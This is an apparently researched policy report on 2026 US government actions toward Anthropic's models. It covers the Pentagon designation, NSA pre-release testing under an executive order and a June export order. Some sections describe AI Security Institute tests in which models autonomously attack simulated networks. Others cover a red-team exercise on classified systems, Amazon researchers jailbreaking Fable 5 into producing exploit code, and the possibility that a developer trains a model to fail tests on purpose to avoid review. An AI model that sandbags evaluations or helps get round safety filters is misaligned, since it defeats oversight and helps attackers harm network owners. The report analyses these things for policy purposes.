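Anthropic's terms could still restrict the Pentagon's work after the Pentagon stops buying Claude if a contractor, such as a missile maker, uses Claude in its design software. The government made a similar argument to Judge Lin, and Michael returned to it on television in November, asking who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". Lin had already noted in her August ruling that Michael's March assessment did not mention subcontractors, and that the ordinary rules for excluding companies appear to cover them. However, those rules exempt products sold off the shelf,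 and commercial AI models may well qualify for that exemption. The Pentagon could perhaps have dealt with this by forbidding the use of Claude in particular contracts, which would have done much less damage to Anthropic.

Anthropic's supporters argue that the government used a law against sabotage to win a contract dispute. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this argument, since he offered to spare Anthropic if it accepted his terms. A signed agreement would be unlikely to reassure a secretary who believed that the company might secretly corrupt its models. His threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. But the threat fits the theory that the appeals court accepted, because a buyer can badly need a product and still worry that the seller's conditions will make it fail. The Pentagon continued to use Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after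 the talks collapsed.

Economic pressure on domestic companies may also make suppliers stop telling the military about problems. Anthropic had warned that its product was not reliable enough for a deadly task, which a careful buyer should want to know. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people who work on AI said the measures would discourage professional debate about how the technology could go wrong. The trade association CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. A company that also needs the government's permission to serve foreign customers, as Anthropic did under the June export order, has even more reason to keep quiet about problems.

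The administration did not treat Anthropic as an enemy. Weeks after the designation, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. In September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company. On the public evidence, the Pentagon had good grounds to stop buying Claude and an arguable case for keeping it out of weapons work, but no good grounds for trying to cut Anthropic off from every company that deals with the military.

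### Memorandum 11

On 5 June, while both cases were in progress, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum of October 2024 and sets general rules for how security agencies buy and use AI. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the new memorandum's four pillars as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Agencies are to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial and open-source models to their missions, make sure systems are reliable and controllable, and keep a clear line of human responsibility for their use.

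Several of its provisions read like lessons from the dispute. Agencies must be able to bring in models from several vendors quickly, so that they do not depend on one. Suppose that each vendor has a 10% chance of withdrawing or refusing an important task in a given year. With three vendors, the chance that all of them do so is

0.1³ = 0.1%

if they decide independently. They may not, since the companies hire from the same small group of researchers, who could object to the same things. A spare vendor also helps only if an agency can switch in time, and in March the Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude.

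The memorandum also directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, such as repeatedly limiting how the government uses their models. This is more proportionate than a designation because it doesn't affect the company's other customers. But the phrase is vague enough that a supplier that has refused only twice could worry that it applies, and each time an agency drops a vendor, the agency becomes more dependent on those that remain.

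Vendors must not be able to disable, degrade or materially change a system in service without the government's knowledge and approval. Anthropic could probably have accepted this rule easily, since it had no access to installed models. The rule would matter more for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, which the developer can replace overnight. A drawback is that a company that discovers a dangerous fault would need approval before repairing it.

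In return, the government offers the companies help against theft. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz mention joint security research, shared intelligence about threats, and cooperation to keep adversaries from distilling the companies' models. The two, both fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, assessed the memorandum separately.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government is trying to gain leverage over a technology it "cannot replicate" and cannot easily give up. He approves of the plan to test models inside the security agencies and to write the results the models must achieve into contracts. In his view, the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open who decides which uses are acceptable, and he wants Congress to decide rather than the developer, the President's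 lawyers or the courts.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He likes the emphasis on commanders' responsibility, but doubts that people will trust this administration to respect its own written limits. He also asks what the country gains by depriving itself of one of the best AI companies.

The privacy group EPIC is much more critical. Biden's memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, required extra scrutiny for others and set minimum precautions. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC complains that the new memorandum has no equivalent. It also objects to a passage about the privacy of "American citizens", because the law also protects many non-citizens in the United States. The wording cannot remove their rights, but an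 official who relies on the memorandum might overlook them.

EPIC's complaint also weakens the Pentagon's reply that existing rules covered Anthropic's two concerns. The memorandum removed one set of those rules and ordered the Pentagon to revise another, its directive on autonomous weapons, within ninety days. A supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" therefore agrees to whatever the rules later allow, and the Pentagon can rewrite some of those rules by itself. Congress could make that agreement safer for both sides by putting the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into a statute, which neither the Pentagon nor a company could change alone.

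## The National Security Agency's testing of unreleased models, 2026

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's newest model while the Pentagon was in court defending its ban on the company, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave more than 40 organisations access so that they could repair their systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect banks and power plants, was not among them, Axios reported two days later. No rule determined which agencies should see such a model first, or whether any should. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA the leading role in testing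 such models before their release.

### What Mythos Preview could do

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

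A real attack needs many such skills in sequence, so the institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from scouting the network to controlling all of it, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

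With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In May the institute reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). This is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much by chance roughly one time in six. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an attack on industrial equipment, gives better evidence. The April version could not complete it, but the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

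Both simulations were easier than many real targets because they had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute's staff also told the model to attack and gave it network access. They concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests may understate what a wealthy attacker could do, because the institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and results were still improving at that limit.

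The institute also shortened its estimate of how long models' cyber abilities took to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The change raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether they marked the start of a new trend or a single jump.

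Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet caused no catastrophe when it launched. The lack of a catastrophe is reassuring, but it is weak evidence because attackers need time to learn a new tool and victims may not notice a break-in for months. If the two models are equally capable, a government that worried only about Anthropic's would miss much of the danger.

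### The warnings of June

In June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director, Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Economist cited the remark, which set off a wave of speculation online. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) explains that the work was a red-team exercise by authorised testers, not a hack by outsiders.

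Officials then disputed the remark. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems*, one told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified some flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The Economist's defence editor wrote that an official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd. In Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI*, he called it a mistake to have quoted the senator without caveats. The New York Times reported that the NSA had since lost access to Mythos in the dispute over exports.

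Finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it, because other defences may still protect the network. Warner's account was second-hand, but the anonymous officials who corrected it had a reason to make classified networks sound secure. The NSA has not said what it found. The safest conclusion is that the model, used by skilled testers, quickly found some flaws in networks that the government guards unusually well. The British results are better evidence of the model's abilities, because the institute described its tests.

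On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), six officials predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They advised installing updates faster, isolating or replacing outdated systems, limiting access to important ones, and rehearsing for a break-in. They admitted that none of this advice was new.

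The statement contains no test results and describes the coming change too vaguely for anyone to check later whether it arrived within months. But its advice would be worth following even if the forecast were wrong, so the agencies did not need to be very confident in the forecast to give that advice.

Mythos Preview is a better explanation for Trump's order than the Five Eyes statement, which came almost three weeks after the order. By early May the White House was already considering a formal review of new models, partly because of Mythos, according to Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, also mentions the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and cases in which models got round their developers' restrictions.

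### Executive Order 14409 step by step

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text of the order. Section 3 sets out a procedure for models with advanced hacking abilities:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmarking process to measure these abilities. They also set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". They had 60 days, until 1 August.
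2. The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Pentagon.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on is covered.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
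5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners.

The government gets its 30 days with a model before trusted partners get early access, for which the order sets no length, and the public gets the model last. This sequence is meant to give defenders a head start. The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate, and creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to confirm software flaws and distribute fixes. Even with a head start, a rural hospital with one computer technician may take longer than a month to install the fixes.

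The order is unclear about exactly what the NSA's director decides. Its phrase "such a determination" could refer to the general threshold, the decision on a particular model, or both. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads it as making the director the gatekeeper for models, and points out that a civilian body could have had this role.

Developers' participation is voluntary at every step. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A developer can therefore refuse to take part without breaking any rule in the order, and the NSA gains no power to block a release if a test goes badly. But the clause limits only Section 3, so officials keep all their powers under other laws. Within weeks, the government had used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

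The procedure also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the reviews are too short. It also notes that the order provides no new money, and that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

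### The unpublished framework

The voluntary part of the procedure needed detailed terms, such as who in the government may use a model and how they must protect it. A White House official said on 3 August that the framework setting out these terms was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

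The companies already had some experience with such reviews. The government had worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and on 21 July Google said it had supplied its 3.5 Flash Cyber model early. In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor expected the framework to resemble these existing evaluations.

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House nevertheless planned to show the framework's details only to participating companies. The official told Axios that the framework's unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast [it] to everyone". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

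This secrecy causes practical problems. A small developer that was not at the meeting must decide, without knowing the scheme's terms, whether to join. It also cannot tell whether larger competitors are getting earlier notice of what the government wants, a concern reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Allied governments do not know whether they can be trusted partners. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, objects that the public will not learn the reasons behind any result. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained of "secret, voluntary rules" for the world's most important technology.

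At the August meeting officials also told companies that the scheme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exemption makes little difference for Chinese models, because their developers would be very unlikely to submit them to an American intelligence agency before release, and the NSA can download them afterwards. It is harder to defend for American open-weight models. Nobody can recall published weights, so a test before release is more valuable for these models than for closed ones. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted mandatory reviews of both open-weight and closed models.

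On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency was talking to developers to gain "access to all the models". According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, he named no companies and did not confirm that any had given the NSA an unreleased model, or say whether the scheme was fully running. He wanted the access partly to help the NSA adopt better AI faster, a different purpose from checking whether a model is dangerous.

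### Civilian testers and European powers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had been examining unreleased models for longer than the NSA. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards might otherwise hide.

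CAISI's remit is broader than the order's, covering both national security and public safety, and it continues to study models after release. But Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told CNN that it has few staff and little computing power compared with the companies it tests. The order does not name CAISI, and it gives CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), only a right to be consulted.

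Before the order, CAISI had also published comparisons of American and Chinese models that outsiders could check. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that after the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reviews while they put the new system in place. The article relays a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. If the story is right, the public could temporarily learn less about other dangers while officials set up a classified process for one kind.

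The European Union can legally compel developers to cooperate. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and other information needed to check that it is obeying the act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

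| | NSA under the order | CAISI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Executive order | Agreements with developers | Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act |
| Can a developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | Only at the risk of a fine |
| Main subject | Cyber abilities | National security and public safety | Compliance with the act, and risks to the whole Union |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Before and after release | No fixed period before release |
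| What the public can read | The order, but neither the benchmark nor the framework | Some reports, reportedly paused in 2026 | The powers, their conditions and the fines |

A company can ask the EU's courts to review a fine, while the American order gives developers no right they can enforce against the government. However, an EU investigation that begins after release may come too late to stop a model's misuse, and the Commission has no signals intelligence agency to tell it how foreign states attack networks. The NSA has that knowledge, and the American procedure is designed to find dangers earlier. Still, the EU has shown that a government can publish its powers, and the limits on them, without publishing the tests it will run.

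### Setting a standard and judging by it

The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argues that the order gives the NSA's director too much control. The director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch mistakes.

Mistakes are likely even if everyone is honest. Suppose that the benchmark has 100 tasks of similar difficulty and that a model is covered if it solves at least 60. A model that would solve 62% of such tasks in the long run will score below 60 about 30% of the time by chance. With 400 tasks and the same 60% threshold, it will fall short about 19% of the time. An outside assessor could repeat the test or point out that the benchmark has too few tasks, that a task is broken, or that testers gave the model too little time, but a developer that knows only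 the result could not.

The NSA also has interests in the outcome. Part of its job is to break into foreign networks, and a model that finds software flaws is useful for that. Rudd also leads Cyber Command, the military's organisation for cyber operations, and had set up a task force to put companies' models on both organisations' most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. The NSA may see covered models early, so a low threshold would give it more models to examine and perhaps to use. But it might favour a high threshold to keep a supplier happy. The order calls for limits on how the government may use a model during the 30 days, but they are in the unpublished framework.

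The Federation's remedy is to have federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models. These private or university-run centres work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on money from the developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The government divides the work in a similar way when it approves cloud computing services. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

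A second assessment by the proposed centres would probably catch technical errors. It would be less effective against bias from the NSA's own interests, because the centres already work for the agencies whose judgement they would be checking, and the Pentagon would choose them. A laboratory that expects its next contract from the Pentagon may hesitate to report that the NSA has set its threshold to suit itself. With more staff and computing power, CAISI could serve as a more independent second assessor. Alternatively, the outside centres could report any disagreement to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members can read classified results. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would be useful in either case, and would not have to reveal anything about the tests.

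### What needs to stay secret

There are strong reasons to keep the benchmark classified. A realistic test of hacking may include unpatched software flaws or methods the NSA itself uses, and publishing these would help attackers. Developers could also train a model on published tasks, which would raise its score without making it better at hacking in general. A developer that wanted to avoid the 30 days could instead train its model to fail those tasks. Even publishing the threshold might help a foreign government by showing what level of ability American officials find alarming.

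These arguments justify the government in hiding the tasks and perhaps the threshold, but not the terms of confidentiality, the criteria for trusted partners or the process for correcting errors. Examiners keep their questions secret but publish the syllabus, the rules and the appeals procedure. Similarly, the AI Security Institute described its simulations and published Mythos Preview's scores without giving instructions for hacking a company.

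The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, defended the informal approach on other grounds, saying that a regulatory regime would harm innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished. AI does change fast, and a threshold fixed in law could soon be useless, so there is good reason to let officials change the rules without a new law. But they could do that and still let developers read the rules, since published documents can be revised too. Biden's 2023 order published its thresholds and told the Commerce Department to keep updating them.

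Secrecy may also make the tests less effective. A developer that knew roughly which abilities worried the government could check for them early in training, when it is easier to add safeguards or plan a restricted release. If it learns that its model is covered only when the model is nearly finished, it has fewer options and more reason to object.

### How voluntary is the NSA's request?

Developers can legally refuse access, but the government asking for it is also a large customer and can restrict exports. Anthropic's experience in 2026 showed other companies how a dispute with the government could harm them. Ropes & Gray predicts that once enough companies join the scheme, others will generally be expected to take part and will face informal pressure if they don't. The choice is harder for foreign developers, since giving a model to an American spy agency may alarm their own governments.

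A hypothetical example shows how little pressure it takes to make a company agree to the tests, even without threats from officials. Suppose a new model will earn $5 billion a year, so a 30-day delay costs about $410 million. If losing contracts or export permission would cost the company $4 billion, it should agree whenever it thinks refusing would raise the chance of such a loss by more than about 10 percentage points. If the company would have spent those 30 days on its own safety checks anyway, the delay costs it almost nothing, and a much smaller increase in risk is enough to justify agreeing.

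But developers also have good reasons to agree. The NSA may find a danger that a company's own staff missed, and its warning could keep the company from releasing a model that criminals would use against hospitals. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government tests in 2024, long before the designation or the export order, and Amodei wanted the tests to be compulsory. So the largest companies' participation would not prove that the government had forced them. A smaller company with less to gain from the NSA's expertise, and less money to cover a delay, might agree mainly out of fear.

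The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s is a precedent. Authors were free to ignore it, and the university mathematicians who did so usually had no product that the government could block from sale abroad.

What happens to a developer that refuses would be more informative. If it kept its contracts and had no unusual trouble with export rules, the scheme could fairly be called voluntary. The government could make this easier to check by publishing a list of participants and promising in writing that other agencies will not take a refusal into account. In August Kosiba would not say which companies had joined, so outsiders could not tell which had refused.

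## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models and the response abroad

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump set up voluntary government testing of new models, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most capable models. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. No government had forced a company to withdraw a leading model before, according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. The controls lasted only 18 days, but customers and governments abroad learned that they could lose access to an American model overnight.

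### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, which used it to find flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the public. When a user asked it for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, it passed the request to a weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains.

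Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he told him the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

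The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

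Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

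In return, Anthropic promised to look actively for security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to DW. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to its models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supply computing power for government research. The government thus used a compulsory power to get more of the access that Trump's order had left voluntary.

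### Why a rule about foreigners stopped service for everyone

Under the "deemed export" rule in American export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to a Canadian on a student visa in Boston and an Indian engineer in Anthropic's office, as well as to a customer in Paris.

The order took effect immediately, and in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) the company explains that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a customer is, but not which passport they hold. Even a good check would have left the company exposed. Suppose that it had screened 100 million users, of whom 10% were foreign, and correctly identified 99% of the foreigners. It would still have let through

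100,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 100,000

people whom the order barred. Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, so a complete shutdown was the safest way to comply.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. Officials had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters normally concern named buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

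The letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for finding such a risk, but knows of no earlier case in which the government used these grounds to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

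It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the customer receives only answers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

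Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the order at least legally plausible. Export rules cover information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and a model's answer might contain such information, for example about a controlled hacking tool. This argument supports restricting particular answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government must also show that the developer's filters cannot block those answers.

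Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because earlier courts had treated published computer code as protected speech. Daniel Bernstein made a similar argument against the encryption rules in the 1990s. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Lutnick's withdrawal of it may have left the court with nothing to decide, so the next company to receive such a letter could face the same legal uncertainty.

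### How dangerous was the flaw?

Amazon's researchers worded their requests so that Fable 5 found several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the flaws as minor and previously known. It did not mention the exploit code until 30 June.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, and some, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including Anthropic's small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave criminals nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios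 that the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders normally ask.

This does not fully answer the government's concern, because a more persistent attacker might have extracted something worse by the same method. Anthropic replied that it had designed its filters with this in mind. They block clearly dangerous requests and a wide margin of probably harmless ones, and Amazon's method reached only into the margin. Testers had searched for thousands of hours without finding a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. That is good evidence that such a jailbreak was hard to find but weaker evidence that none existed, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find one.

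During the shutdown the company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, at the cost of rejecting more innocent requests from programmers. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Anthropic says that the few answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it monitors for misuse. But the calculation shows why no developer can promise that a jailbreak will never work again. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials had been insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. By Anthropic's account, testers at CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the order, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily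 strong.

### The government's case

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, was the order's main public defender. He wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. New Kerala (2026) quotes Sacks complaining that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" but now denied that a way around the model's safeguards was serious. Tom's Hardware reports that he wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. The government lifted it within three weeks, which is some evidence against Leicht's prediction that security measures would be irreversible, though Anthropic's new commitments remained.

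Officials also had good reason to be cautious on 12 June. A credible company had given them a report, several others had called, and Anthropic itself had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release two months earlier. They could not yet know how narrow the jailbreak was. Withdrawing Fable 5 for a few days would cost Anthropic some revenue, but any criminals who had used it to find serious flaws would keep what they had learned. So a short pause for testing was reasonable even if the jailbreak would probably turn out to be minor.

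The form of the order is harder to defend. The jailbreak would have worked equally well for American and foreign criminals, and Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries. The order also barred the company's foreign researchers from the models, although Anthropic may have needed some of them to fix the flaw. GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet an official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they had not reached the level of Mythos. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of a standard review process and of proportionate remedies. For instance, officials might have asked Anthropic to send every request about software security to a weaker model until testers had finished.

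The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. The Washington Post's reporting, as relayed by Herrera and Nolan, suggests another reason, which is concern about foreign users. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Concern about foreign users would justify an export control much better than a jailbreak would, but Sacks did not give it as the reason.

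### OpenAI's customers

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Anthropic's partial relief, to only a small group of customers. It had shown the model to the government beforehand and limited the launch at the government's request. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI agreed, for the first time, to let officials vet these customers one by one. The company's statement, which Mayer Brown quotes, says only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Vetting would have let officials reject customers, but if OpenAI only sent them a list, it still decided who got the model.

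OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step", and the general release followed on 9 July, after a modest delay of two weeks. Trump's order of 2 June said that it created no mandatory licence, but someone familiar with Anthropic's case told Axios that there was now a "de-facto licensing regime". An ordinary licensing system has published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal, whereas a foreign hospital that wanted GPT-5.6 in June had no published rules on whether it qualified or how to challenge a refusal.

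### "Digital nuclear weapons"

On 30 June CIA Director John Ratcliffe told an Amazon conference in Washington that it would not be misplaced to call the abilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The Straits Times took the remark as a tacit defence of the government's restrictions. Ratcliffe also said that since taking office 18 months earlier he had made tracking new technologies his highest priority, "right up there with China".

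The comparison is reasonable in some respects. Only a few organisations can build the most capable models, and a hostile state that obtained one could use it against hospitals, banks or power stations.

The known effects are very different, though. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city, while the British tests of Mythos Preview showed that it could take over small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. Attackers also can't use a software flaw after the owner repairs it, and the same model can help the owner find it first. Restricting the model therefore takes a tool away from defenders as well as attackers. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, argues that the order on Anthropic's models ended up hurting defenders.

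AI models are also much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. In tests by the British and American governments, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. The testers also tried it on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. The gap was large, and Kimi K3's one success in the network test may have been partly luck. But Mythos Preview had first completed such an attack only that April. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls, and Kimi K3's results support their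 view more than Ratcliffe's.

The government's conduct also suggests that officials did not take the comparison with nuclear weapons literally. Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5 on the day Ratcliffe spoke, but nobody would put a nuclear weapon on general sale because its safeguards had improved.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

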